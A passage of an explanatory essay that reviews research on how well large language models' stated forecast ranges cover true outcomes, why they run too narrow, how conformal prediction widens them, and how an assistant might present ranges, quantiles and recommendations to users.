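The three main models were small and cheap, and their 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. Asking for higher coverage barely helped. Ranges from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, one of the three, contained the answer 63% of the time at a stated coverage of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. People also tend to give much the same range whatever percentage is requested.

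Larger models did even worse on a different task. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 400 population statistics about personality, health and jobs. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in print. The models' 95% ranges contained the right answer between 9% and 44% of the time. The figure was about 43% for Anthropic's large Claude Opus 4.5 and about 10% for its small Claude Haiku 4.5. When models spent more effort on reasoning, they gave wider ranges, but these didn't contain the right answer significantly more often.

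Some of those misses came from poor estimates as well as narrow ranges. On percentage questions from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median of the true answers was 40%. Some questions were also vague. One asked what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", which depends on the cutoff the researchers chose.

Both of these tests asked about quantities that were already fixed, so strictly speaking the ranges were credible intervals rather than prediction intervals. QuantSightBench, a test by Qin and Andriushchenko, asked for forecasts. It has 1,000 questions based on news from September 2025 to January 2026, such as one about the size of that year's silver supply shortfall. Eleven models could search a collection of older articles before giving a 90% range, but none reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 79.1%, while GPT-5.4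 reached 75.3% and DeepSeek v3.2 reached 61.5%.

Coverage depended a lot on the size of the answer. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. The models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so a range's width gave some indication of the estimate's accuracy.

When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for ranges without specifying a percentage, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Like the US Department of Agriculture's price ranges, these ranges had no stated coverage, so nobody can tell whether they were overprecise. People who ask a chatbot for a forecast rarely specify a percentage either. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, its answer included a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million, with no percentage.

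### Newer models and mixed results

The most encouraging results come from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). A treatment effect is the change that an intervention causes, such as the effect of a school phone ban. The models read researchers' registered study plans, then forecast the results without searching the web. All the results came out in 2026, after the models' knowledge cut-offs. The 1,459 questions came from 36 papers, though the newest models could be tested only on the later papers.

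Each model gave a 10th and a 90th percentile, which together make an 80% range. For five models (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5), these ranges contained the reported effect between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. For the older GPT-5.1, the figure was 65.3%, the only result significantly different from 80%.

Vivalt's models also tended to make larger errors when their ranges were wider, so a reader could use width to judge which forecasts to rely on. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy in six earlier models. Vivalt's models did not get good coverage by being vague about everything. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for simply forecasting the average effect in the other papers.

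The result is less precise than it would be with 1,459 independent questions. Errors within a paper are related, because a model that misjudges an intervention will probably misjudge several of its effects. GPT-6 Astra's results are based on 21 papers, so its true coverage could differ from 80% by several percentage points without the test detecting it.

Other recent tests have been less encouraging, even with the same model. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) asked AI agents to estimate from artificial data how much one thing affected another. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score on the more realistic of their two exams, but its 95% ranges for effects contained the truth only 46% of the time. Every other model also fell short of 95%. Most ranges that missed were centred near the truth but too narrow. The exams had few questions of this kind, sometimes only seven in a run, so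 the exact figures are uncertain.

One possible reason is that ranges from standard software don't account for the chance that the analyst (here, an AI agent) chose the wrong model, a problem Chatfield described.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, asked DeepSeek V4 to forecast how planned changes to machine-learning experiments would affect the results. In one set of experiments, its 80% ranges contained the outcome between 45.8% and 53.5% of the time, depending on what other information it was given. Written explanations of why a change should work made the ranges 21% wider on average, but the ranges contained the outcome 49% of the time with the explanations and 51% without. Widening ranges doesn't help if the extra width goes to forecasts that didn't need it or if the centre of the range moves away from the outcome.

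AI systems built to forecast series of numbers, such as daily sales, do much better. *t0* (2026) compares four of them on a standard collection of data, and their 80% ranges contained 79.8%, 79.4%, 78.3% and 74.4% of outcomes. But the software released with the t0 model returned the 10th percentile when a user asked for the 1st, and the 90th when asked for the 99th. Someone who requested a 98% range would have received one that contained about 78% of outcomes.

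### Model, task or prompt

These coverage figures are hard to compare because the stated coverage ranged from 80% to 99%. A fairer comparison is how wide the ranges were relative to how wide they should have been. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains 75% of outcomes reaches 1.15 standard deviations each side of the centre, while a calibrated 90% range reaches 1.64. A "90%" range with 75% coverage is therefore about 0.7 of its proper width. The same calculation for each test gives:

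| Test | What the models estimated | Stated coverage | Observed coverage | Share of proper width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Rough quantities | 99% | 65% | 0.36 |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Numbers in future news | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% | 0.53 to 0.76 |
| Ning and colleagues | Results of machine-learning experiments | 80% | 45.8% to 53.5% | 0.48 to 0.57 |
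| Leban and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | Effects in artificial data | 95% | 46% | 0.31 |
| Vivalt, GPT-5.1 | Effects in economic studies | 80% | 65.3% | 0.73 |
| Vivalt, five newer models | Effects in economic studies | 80% | 74.7% to 82.9% | 0.89 to 1.07 |

Newer models can't fully explain Vivalt's results. Claude Opus 4.6's ranges were at least 0.89 of their proper width for economic effects in Vivalt's test, but only 0.68 for news questions in QuantSightBench. GPT-6 Astra's ranges were also roughly calibrated in one test but far too narrow in another.

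Coverage still depends on the model. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same coverage on the news questions, at 74.6% and 73.6%, but only GPT-5.1 fell well short on the economic ones. Qin and Andriushchenko also found that newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company.

The task probably explains part of the difference. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found that models, like people, are most overconfident on hard questions and tend to be underconfident on easy ones. In one test, eleven models guessed the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age they had reached. The models then estimated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers compared these estimates with official life tables. The models' average estimate for being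 within 1 year was 34%, but the real chance was under 10%.

Economic effects may be easier to put a range around than figures in the news. Most of these effects are small, and a study's plan usually gives the number of participants, which a model can use to estimate how much the result could vary by chance. A model forecasting the silver shortfall has no similar information to work from.

Vivalt's prompt may also have helped. Vivalt asked for separate quantiles and told the models to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and chance variation in the study. Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a 90% range and a median, without listing sources of uncertainty. People are somewhat less overprecise when they give the two limits separately, and the same could be true of LLMs. Vivalt also asked for 80% ranges, which may be easier to get right than 90% ranges. For three models that Qin and Andriushchenko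 tested at 80%, 90% and 95%, coverage fell further below the target as the target rose.

Vivalt also used the highest reasoning effort setting available, while most of Ning and colleagues' forecasts used a low one. But more effort doesn't always improve coverage. On QuantSightBench questions with background information, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but made no clear difference to GPT-5.1's.

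No experiment has separated these explanations. Running both prompts on both sets of questions, with the same models and the same stated coverage, would separate them. Until then, a model's good coverage on one kind of question is weak evidence about its coverage on another.

### Why LLMs give narrow ranges

Epstein and colleagues' explanation is that LLMs neglect the tails, the unlikely values at either end of a distribution. In their theory, a model's information supports a full distribution, but each time it answers, it uses only a random slice of that distribution and treats the slice as the whole. If the slice holds a share β of the probability, a range with stated coverage c will really cover

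**observed coverage = c × β**

With β at 0.66, a 90% range would contain the answer 59% of the time, a 95% range 63% and a 99% range 65%. This is close to the pattern in FermiEval, where coverage barely changed as the stated confidence level rose.

The theory describes the pattern but doesn't explain why a model would use only a slice. Researchers could still check its prediction that if the slice moves from one answer to the next, the ranges should move too. Epstein and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, someone could recover the right 90% range by asking the model many times, then taking the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits.

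Vivalt's results fit this prediction only loosely. When the models forecast the same effects twice, GPT-5.1's forecasts changed by an average of 0.040 standard deviations, and the other five models' by 0.011 to 0.019. GPT-5.1 also had the narrowest ranges relative to its errors. But it is only one model, and it was also the least accurate, which could explain both results.

Another FermiEval result suggests that LLMs' written ranges are too narrow partly because they understate the uncertainty in the models' internal probabilities. An LLM calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and Epstein and colleagues used these probabilities to build new ranges for GPT-4o-mini. Coverage rose to 85% for 90% ranges and 90% for 99% ranges. The new ranges' interval scores were better at 95% and 99% but worse at 90%.

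A second explanation is that training on human approval rewards confidence. After an LLM has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. They often use a reward model, a separate system that learns to predict which answers people prefer. If raters like narrow ranges, as many people do, this training could teach the LLM to give them.

There is good evidence that training on human feedback affects the confidence LLMs express in ways other than ranges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with confident phrases 0.82 and statements with hedging phrases −1.86. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested favoured answers with high stated confidence, and that LLMs were more overconfident after this training.

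*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models on multiple-choice questions before and after this later stage of training. It measured the average gap between the probability a model gave to an answer and how often answers given that probability were right. The gap was about 6 percentage points before the training and 22 points after it, when people used the models in the normal chat format. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) also found that this stage of training raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

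But there seems to be no direct evidence that training on human approval makes numerical ranges narrower. All these studies tested either the models' wording or the probability that an answer was right. The later stage of training also includes more than human ratings, so comparing models before and after it can't show which part caused the harm.

There are also reasons to doubt that the effect would carry over. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that human raters disliked hedging phrases but didn't favour confident ones, and Gaertig and Simmons found that people can dislike a hesitant adviser while accepting uncertainty in numbers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) also found that for several models trained on human feedback, the confidence they wrote down was often better calibrated than their internal probabilities, the opposite of what Epstein and colleagues found for ranges.

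Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention a simpler possibility from earlier research, that models imitate how people express uncertainty. If most ranges in a model's training text are too narrow, a model that copies them well will be overprecise even before it is trained on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers could test this by asking the same open models for 90% ranges before and after that training.

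### Correcting ranges with past errors

Nobody needs to know why ranges are too narrow in order to widen them. Conformal prediction sets the width of ranges from past errors so that they reach a chosen coverage. Suppose a baker has used an AI assistant's point forecasts for ten Saturdays. Ignoring direction, the errors were 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14, 18 and 25 loaves. The forecast for next Saturday is 100, and the baker wants an 80% range:

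1. Sort the errors from smallest to largest, as above.
2. Add 1 to the number of errors and multiply by the coverage wanted. This gives 11 × 0.8 = 8.8.
3. Round up to 9 and take the ninth-smallest error, which is 18 loaves.
4. Add and subtract that error from the new forecast. The range is 82 to 118 loaves.

This works because, if next Saturday is like the previous ten, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 11 errors. So the chance that it is no larger than the ninth-smallest past error is 9/11, or 82%. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the assistant doesn't have to forecast well, though a bad one's ranges will be very wide.

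For a 90% range, the second step gives 9.9, so the baker uses the tenth error and gets a range of 75 to 125. For a 95% range, it gives 10.45, which would require an eleventh error. The baker would need at least 19 past errors for a 95% range and 99 for a 99% range.

This simple version gives every week's range the same width, so it ignores what the assistant knows about which weeks are harder to forecast. Epstein and colleagues instead adjusted the models' own ranges. They scored each past outcome by its distance from the nearest limit of its range, counting the distance as positive if the outcome fell outside the range and negative if it fell inside. If the range was 90 to 110 loaves, sales of 116 would score 6 and sales of 105 would score −5. They then chose one of these scores by the same ranking method and moved both limits of every new range outwards by that amount.

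The adjusted ranges came close to their stated coverage, and the average interval score improved by 25% at 90% coverage and by 59% at 99%. Hobor and colleagues scaled each range in proportion to its width and also came close to 95% coverage in most cases. They say the ranges had to grow two to five times, but their formula extends the new range by that multiple of the original full width on each side of the estimate, so the new ranges are four to ten times as wide.

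Conformal prediction can also narrow ranges that are too wide. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applied it to weather forecasts from 1 to 15 days ahead. Most of the original ranges were too narrow, but some were too wide, and it corrected both. A score for the accuracy of the whole forecast hardly changed, so the better coverage didn't come from needlessly wide ranges.

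### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average. If one Saturday in ten has a street festival, ranges that contain a bakery's sales on 95% of ordinary Saturdays and 45% of festival Saturdays will have 90% coverage overall. A baker who cares most about festivals would have ranges that miss on more than half of those days.

*Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026) found that methods with good overall coverage had too little coverage where effects varied most. Giving more weight to similar past cases raised coverage in the part of the data where it was lowest from 87% to 98%. But about 5% of the new ranges were infinitely wide, because there were too few similar cases.

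Another remedy is to calculate a separate adjustment for each type of case, as in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a study of weather-related power cuts. The guarantee then holds within each type if there are enough past examples. The baker would need records from at least nine festivals before the method could give a 90% range for another.

The guarantee is also an average over the different sets of past errors the baker might have seen. If her ten Saturdays were unusually easy to forecast, all her later ranges will be too narrow. A 90% range based on the largest of ten errors has an 11% chance of covering less than 80% of future outcomes. Using more past errors makes this less likely.

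The most serious problem is that the future may not resemble the past. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tested 95% conformal ranges on new cases that differed more and more from the old ones. Coverage was 95.3% with no change and fell to 89.5%, 81.3% and 70.9% as the difference grew. Giving more weight to old cases that resembled the new ones raised coverage to 96.1% under the largest change. But 500 past cases then held only as much information as about 73 equally weighted ones, and the correction works only if someone can estimate how the cases have changed.

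For an AI assistant, conditions could change whenever the developer updates the model or users start asking about something new. A correction based on how last year's model forecast sales may be wrong for this year's model when it forecasts elections. The developer also has to wait for outcomes before correcting the ranges, which can take months for economic forecasts.

### What narrow ranges cost

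The harm from an overprecise range depends on the decision. Suppose a calibrated 90% range for next Saturday's sales is 80 to 120 loaves, but the assistant gives 86 to 114 as its 90% range. That range is 70% as wide as it should be, so it will contain actual sales about 75% of the time, roughly as often as GPT-5.4's ranges contained the correct answers to the news questions.

If the baker takes the assistant's range at face value and assumes a bell curve, she will place the quantile with the lowest expected cost too close to 100. In standard deviations from the median, let x be the amount she bakes and q the quantile she needs. Her expected cost is then proportional to

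**φ(x) + x × (Φ(x) − q)**

where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below it. The best x for the 0.75 quantile is 0.67, but the narrow range leads her to choose 0.47. The formula gives 0.325 for her choice and 0.318 for the best one, so she pays about 2% more than she needs to. For other costs, the results are:

| Cost of a missing loaf compared with a surplus one | Percentile needed | Best order | Order from the narrow range | Chance of running out, intended and actual | Extra expected cost |
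|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 75th | 108 | 106 | 25%, 32% | 2% |
| 9 times | 90th | 116 | 111 | 10%, 19% | 9% |
| 19 times | 95th | 120 | 114 | 5%, 13% | 16% |
| 99 times | 99th | 128 | 120 | 1%, 5% | 43% |

A range that is 30% too narrow does little harm in ordinary decisions about stock, but it does much more when running out would be a disaster, as it might be for a hospital ordering blood. Using such a range, a hospital that intended to run out one week in a hundred would run out about one week in twenty.

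Even at the 99th percentile, using the narrow range is much better than ignoring uncertainty and ordering the median. The expected cost would be 1.43 times the minimum with the narrow range, compared with 15 times with the median. But the expected cost rises quickly as ranges get narrower. At the 99th percentile, it would be nearly six times the minimum with a range 30% of its proper width, like the best ones in Hobor and colleagues' test.

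A range that is too narrow can reverse a yes-or-no decision. In the road-salting example, the calibrated range of 30°F to 40°F implied a 22% chance of freezing, above the 17% threshold for salting. If the range were only 70% as wide, the manager would put the chance at 14% and leave the road unsalted. The expected cost would be about $1,330 instead of $1,000.

These figures probably understate the harm at the extremes, because they assume that errors follow a bell curve and that the assistant shrinks every part of it equally. Real forecasts can miss by far more than a bell curve would imply. If LLMs underestimate the tails in particular, their 99th percentiles, where mistakes already do the most harm, will be further off than their 75th.

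## Ways for an AI assistant to present a range

Even a calibrated range is of little use if people can't work out what to do with it. In its reply to Qin and Andriushchenko about Montréal's population in 2027, for example, GPT-5.1 gave a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million and a point forecast of about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area. It linked the lower limit to a decline like the one Québec's statistics institute projects, and the upper limit to a continuation of the recent trend. It also offered to redo the forecast for the city alone.

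That is more helpful than a bare number, but the missing percentage matters a great deal. Suppose an official wants to know whether the area will pass 5 million people. If 4.76 million is the median and each side of the forecast follows half a bell curve, the chance depends on the coverage of the range:

| If 4.52 to 4.96 million is a | Chance of more than 5 million |
|---|---|
| 50% range | 21% |
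| 80% range | 6% |
| 90% range | 2% |

An official who would start preparing at a 10% chance should act in the first case and not in the other two.

### Stating the coverage

The simplest improvement is to give the percentage. Asking an LLM for a range with a specific percentage also seems to improve the range itself. When Qin and Andriushchenko specified 90%, GPT-5.4's average interval score, calculated on logarithms, improved from 11.4 to 7.3, and Claude Opus 4.6's improved from 10.7 to 7.0. The comparison is a little unfair to the ranges requested without a percentage, because those prompts didn't mention the 90% target.

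Phrases such as "very likely" are a poor substitute for numbers, because people attach different probabilities to them. Counts may be easier to understand than percentages. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues) cites research in which more medical experts correctly interpreted a test result when they saw counts of patients. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* cites a skin cancer screening study in which counts helped people adjust how much they relied on an AI system. But in LeClerc's road-salting experiment, "days out of 100" led to only slightly cheaper choices than percentages did.

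An assistant could give both the chance that the outcome will fall inside the range and how often to expect one outside it: "There is a 90% chance that sales will be between 80 and 120 loaves. About 1 Saturday in 10 should fall outside a range like this." The second sentence reminds the baker that sales can fall outside the range. No experiment described here tested this wording, so the main reason to use it is that it should help people understand the forecast.

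### Ranges that vary from case to case

To show which forecasts are less certain than usual, an assistant has to give them wider ranges, because a percentage does not show this. People also have to notice the difference in width.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested this with sets of labels instead of numbers. People identified objects photographed from awkward angles, emotions in online comments, or the kind of thing a name referred to. Some worked alone. Others saw the three labels that an AI model considered most likely. A final group saw conformal sets, which contained more labels when the model was less sure. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of set on past examples and told people what it was. On new examples, the sets compared as follows:

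| Task | Labels to choose from | Average size of conformal sets | Coverage of conformal sets | Coverage of three-label sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.68 | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.49 | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Names | 10 | 1.82 | 98.2% | 98.3% |

In all three tasks, people who saw conformal sets were more accurate than people who saw three labels, even though the conformal sets had slightly lower coverage. Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people used the uncertainty information in the size of the sets.

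Another possible explanation is that some of the benefit came from learning the model's top-ranked label. The researchers didn't reveal which label that was, so people who saw three labels couldn't identify it, but people who saw a conformal set with one label could. The top-ranked label was right 83% of the time for objects and 91% for names. A fourth group that saw this label with its probability would help to separate the two explanations.

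*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* explains why a coverage guarantee may not help someone decide. The guarantee holds only on average, but people often take it to apply to the case in front of them. A prediction set also doesn't show how likely each of its members is, so there is no single right way to use it. According to research the paper cites, sets are ideal for people who want to protect themselves against the worst case, but not everyone wants that.

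The paper's example is a doctor who looks at a patient's photograph of a skin condition. Suppose missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary referral. The doctor should then refer anyone with more than a 2% chance of melanoma. A set containing melanoma and psoriasis doesn't show whether the chance of melanoma is 1% or 40%. A 90% set could even leave out melanoma when its chance is 5%, and the guarantee would still hold. With a calibrated probability of melanoma, the doctor could decide whether to refer the patient.

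Much of this applies to numerical ranges too. A 90% range leaves out the extreme outcomes that matter most to a hospital ordering blood. A range that is always the same width, like the three-label sets, doesn't show when a week is unusually uncertain.

The gain in accuracy is harder to carry over to sales forecasts. People in Cresswell and colleagues' experiment had to pick the right label for a photograph, and they could look at it again to choose between two candidates. The baker can't check next Saturday's sales in advance, and the best amount for her to order usually isn't the most likely sales figure.

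People also find a band's width harder to see than the number of labels in a set. In the nurse-scheduling study, 16 hospital staff, most of whom drew up shift schedules, used charts of forecast staff absences and demand for care. On some charts, a shaded 95% band surrounded the forecast line. The staff averaged 0.38 out of 1 when they had to find the days with the least uncertain demand forecast, losing marks both for missing the right days and for naming wrong ones. Many looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, and a note explaining the band didn't prevent the mistake.

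The staff scored 0.94 or more at identifying days that needed a change of schedule, with or without the band. But the software had already highlighted those days, so the scores don't show whether the band would help or harm decisions people made without highlighting. An assistant could avoid the reading problem by stating the comparison: "This range is about twice as wide as usual for a Saturday."

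### Two ranges or twenty dots

In the blog post *Why I prefer 50% rather than 95% intervals*, Gelman argues that 50% ranges are easier to check, because half of them should contain the true value, and that they don't suggest an unrealistic near-certainty. He quotes Bob Carpenter, who warns that people may read 50% ranges as 95% ranges out of habit.

An assistant can reduce that risk by giving two ranges. The baker might see that sales have a 50% chance of being between 92 and 108 loaves and a 90% chance of being between 80 and 120. This shows her that the middle values are more likely. The ends of the ranges also give her the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles. If being a loaf short costs her three times as much as having one left over, she would bake 108 loaves, the 75th percentile.

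People seem to understand charts with two ranges. In *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts*, Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff showed people Covid-19 forecasts with a best guess, a 50% range and a 95% range, and comprehension was good. But participants were only advising imaginary friends about a child's schooling or flu vaccine. Every chart also had both ranges, so the experiments can't show whether two work better than one.

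Two ranges did less well when people had money at stake. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, asked people to decide when to leave for a bus. In one version, they earned 8 coins for every minute at home watching television and 14 for every minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for every minute at the bus stop. The coins determined a real bonus. Each person made up to 40 decisions with one kind of display and saw the result of each. The analysis covered 408 people.

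The researchers scored each choice by its expected payoff, as a share of the highest possible. By the last round, people who saw 50 dots got 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted arrival time, and their choices were more consistent. Twenty dots did nearly as well, as did a curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each time. A chart with 50% and 95% ranges ranked close to the display that showed no uncertainty.

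Kay and colleagues had introduced the dot display two years earlier. Each dot stands for an equal share of the probability, so with 20 dots, each one represents a 5% chance. The dots pile up where outcomes are most likely. For the baker's forecast, the leftmost dot would be at about 76 loaves and the rightmost at about 124.

Dots let people find a quantile by counting. If the baker wants a 25% chance of running out, she counts five dots from the right and bakes 108 loaves, a number between the fifth dot, at 109, and the sixth, at 107. The formula gives the same answer. A baker with different costs could use the same picture and count two dots instead.

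Kay and colleagues tested only whether people could read probabilities from the dots. People's estimates varied slightly less with dots than with a smooth curve, making them 1 to 3 percentage points more precise, though people found the curve more attractive. The later bus experiment is therefore the main evidence that dots improve decisions.

That evidence isn't conclusive, because sentences giving a single limit and its probability outperformed the dots in Wu and colleagues' reanalysis. Fernandes and colleagues had found that such sentences worked well at 60% and 99% but poorly at 85%. They suggest that a single percentage can't suit every decision, because the consequences of a wrong choice vary, whereas dots let people choose their own percentage. Participants also improved over 40 rounds of feedback, which someone who asks a chatbot one question won't get.

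It is less clear whether the display should include a point forecast. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) found that adding averages to several kinds of uncertainty chart slightly biased people's estimates and decisions, as if they were paying less attention to the uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues saw no clear difference in a pilot study. Bus riders also wanted a single predicted time, so leaving it out could annoy people for little benefit.

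In a text-only chat, an assistant could list ten equally likely outcomes. For the baker, these would be 80, 88, 92, 95, 98, 102, 105, 108, 112 and 120 loaves. The list keeps some advantages of dots, but people might mistake it for a forecast of the next ten Saturdays.

### Giving the number the decision needs

People often ask for a forecast because they will act differently if the number is above some threshold. An assistant can ask what the threshold is and give the chance of exceeding it. The official in Montréal would then read "about a 6% chance of more than 5 million people" and wouldn't have to estimate that chance from a range.

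This option has some of the best evidence from decisions, since seeing the chance of freezing helped many of LeClerc's road managers choose better. But the benefit depends on that chance being right, and correcting the coverage of an assistant's ranges doesn't guarantee that its other probabilities are calibrated. The developer should check separately that, for example, events the assistant gives a 20% chance happen about one time in five.

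When the decision is how much to make or buy, the assistant can ask how much worse it is to have too little than too much, and give the matching quantile. If a baker says that running out is three times as bad as having bread left over, the assistant would say "bake 108 loaves" along with the forecast of 100. The user then doesn't have to do the calculation that the production planners in Goodwin and colleagues' experiment seem to have struggled with. In theory this is the best option for such decisions, but no published study seems to have tested an LLM that does it.

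In the closest evidence, recommendations alone didn't significantly help the road managers in LeClerc's study. Kay and colleagues suggest that good recommendations can look bad in hindsight. When the chance of freezing is 17%, salting is barely worthwhile, and it will turn out to be unnecessary on five nights in six. After a few such nights, people may start ignoring the advice. An assistant that also gives the chance of freezing can warn them to expect many unnecessary saltings.

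### A past record and a reason

An assistant should also show how often its ranges have been right. For example, it might say, "Of the last 50 ranges that this model gave for city populations, all labeled 90%, 42 contained the answer." A calibrated forecaster would get 42 or fewer right about 12% of the time, so this record gives little reason for alarm. Such a forecaster would get 37 or fewer right only about 0.1% of the time. The record should cover similar questions and the same version of the model.

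People have rarely had such an informative record. In the nurse-scheduling study, one version of the software compared forecasts with actual demand and absences for about a week and a half of the previous month. If that amounts to 11 independent days, a forecaster whose "95%" ranges contain only 80% of outcomes would still have about a one-in-three chance of missing at most once.

Staff found more of the days with the most uncertain forecast of absences when they saw the record, but they did no better at finding the days with the least uncertain forecast of demand. Their average confidence in their decisions was 5.0 out of 7 without the bands, 3.9 with the bands, and 4.4 with both the bands and the record. The rise from 3.9 to 4.4 could be chance. Everyone saw the record in the final version they tried, so any improvement could have come from practice. The study didn't test whether the record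 improved decisions.

Many users also want to know why a range is wide. Nine of the 16 staff asked for explanations of the forecasts, and one wondered why the software could predict absences precisely on some days but not others. Knowing the reason can help them decide what to do. If the baker's range is wide because the council hasn't decided whether to hold a festival, she can wait for the decision. If sales simply vary, waiting won't help and she needs a safety margin.

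But a reason can persuade people without improving their decisions. The software also suggested six changes to a schedule, with explanations in only one version. Staff liked the explanations, but accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions with or without them. Eye tracking showed that staff who saw explanations spent a larger share of their time looking at the suggestions and a smaller share looking at the schedule. The researchers worry that explanations reassured people instead of helping them check. Best-case and worst-case stories made students' forecasts worse in an earlier experiment, so an assistant should keep its reasons short and attach numbers to them.

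### The Montréal reply, rewritten

To rewrite GPT-5.1's reply, the assistant needs the coverage of the reply's range. Suppose a check against past forecasts shows that it is an 80% range. That percentage and everything calculated from it are invented. The point forecast, the two limits and the reasons come from the original reply.

For a curious reader, the assistant could write:

> Greater Montréal (the metropolitan area, not just the city) will probably have about 4.76 million people in 2027. There is a 50% chance of a population between 4.63 and 4.87 million, and an 80% chance of one between 4.52 and 4.96 million. There is a one-in-five chance that it will fall outside the wider range. The main question is whether recent growth continues or the population starts to decline.

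This version is only slightly longer than a reply with one range, and a reader with no decision to make doesn't need more.

Now suppose that a health planner has to buy clinic capacity in proportion to the population. If there is too little, emergency contracts cost $400,000 for every 10,000 people. If there is too much, the waste is $100,000 for every 10,000 people. These costs are also invented. They make a shortage four times as expensive as a surplus, so the planner needs the 80th percentile:

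> I would plan for about 4.89 million people. The median forecast is lower, at 4.76 million, but running short would cost you four times as much as having capacity left over. This plan still leaves about a 20% chance of running short. If a shortage would cost only twice as much as a surplus, I would plan for 4.83 million, and if it would cost eight times as much, 4.95 million.

With these numbers, shortages and waste would cost an average of about $2.3 million under the new plan, compared with about $3.2 million if the planner bought capacity for 4.76 million people. The forecast is the same in both cases.

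### Unknown costs, overload and responsibility

Many people don't know what their mistakes cost. A baker can count the price of flour, but may have no idea how many customers she loses when the shelves are empty. Rough figures are often good enough, however. If the health planner's real costs are 4 to 1, these are the consequences of using other ratios:

| Cost of a shortage compared with a surplus, as the planner sees it | Population to plan for | Extra expected cost |
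|---|---|---|
| The same | 4.76 million | 40% |
| 2 times | 4.83 million | 9% |
| 4 times | 4.89 million | None |
| 8 times | 4.95 million | 6% |

A planner who is wrong by a factor of two still avoids most of the loss from treating the two mistakes as equal.

An assistant can also ask an easier question, such as "How often could you accept running short?" The answer translates directly into a quantile, so one time in five means the 80th percentile. Kay and colleagues give the example of a bus rider who would accept being late for a meeting one time in 20 but would take more risk with a social gathering. To set the stakes for their experiment, Fernandes and colleagues asked ten regular riders how much money would compensate them for delays of different lengths. The amounts rose roughly in proportion to the delay, which suggests that people can put a price on a familiar mistake.

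If the user can't answer either question, the assistant should give two or three quantiles and say what kind of user each would suit. If it assumed the user's costs without saying so, it would hide a decision that belongs to the user.

Extra detail can also put people off. In the nurse-scheduling study, 23 of 44 comments about the uncertainty display or its explanation were negative and five were positive. One person complained of "far too much information", and another asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" A simpler chart might not help the second person, who wanted to know how to act.

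A common remedy is to put the details behind a button, but people may not press it. In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues asked 192 people to decide whether to shut off a power line that strong winds could bring down. They could add up to 20 wind forecasts to a chart, one at a time. When extra forecasts were free, people typically looked at five or six. When each cost one cent, they were much more likely to decide from the first forecast alone, and their decisions were worse if that forecast was the highest or lowest.

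Online workers earning a few dollars may care more about a cent than an engineer responsible for a power line would. Even so, the result is a good reason to make the first line of a reply safe to act on by itself. For the baker, that line could be "Bake 108 loaves, which leaves a 25% chance of running out." The ranges, the record and the reasons can follow for anyone who wants them.

The most serious objection to recommending a single number is that someone who sees only "108 loaves" doesn't know how uncertain sales are and may blame the assistant when bread is left over. If the assistant is overconfident, a single number also hides this better than a range, which can look suspiciously narrow. One member of the hospital staff said of the scheduling software, "I trust the system", and saw no risk of harm. Others insisted that a human must always check a schedule.

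The assistant can answer part of this objection by showing the chance of running out and the assumed costs beside its recommendation. The baker can then see what the number depends on and change it if she disagrees. But the eye-tracking results suggest she may still accept the number without looking at this information. When a mistake could hurt somebody, an organisation should decide in advance who sets the costs and who has to approve the result.

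### A trial to separate better decisions from greater trust

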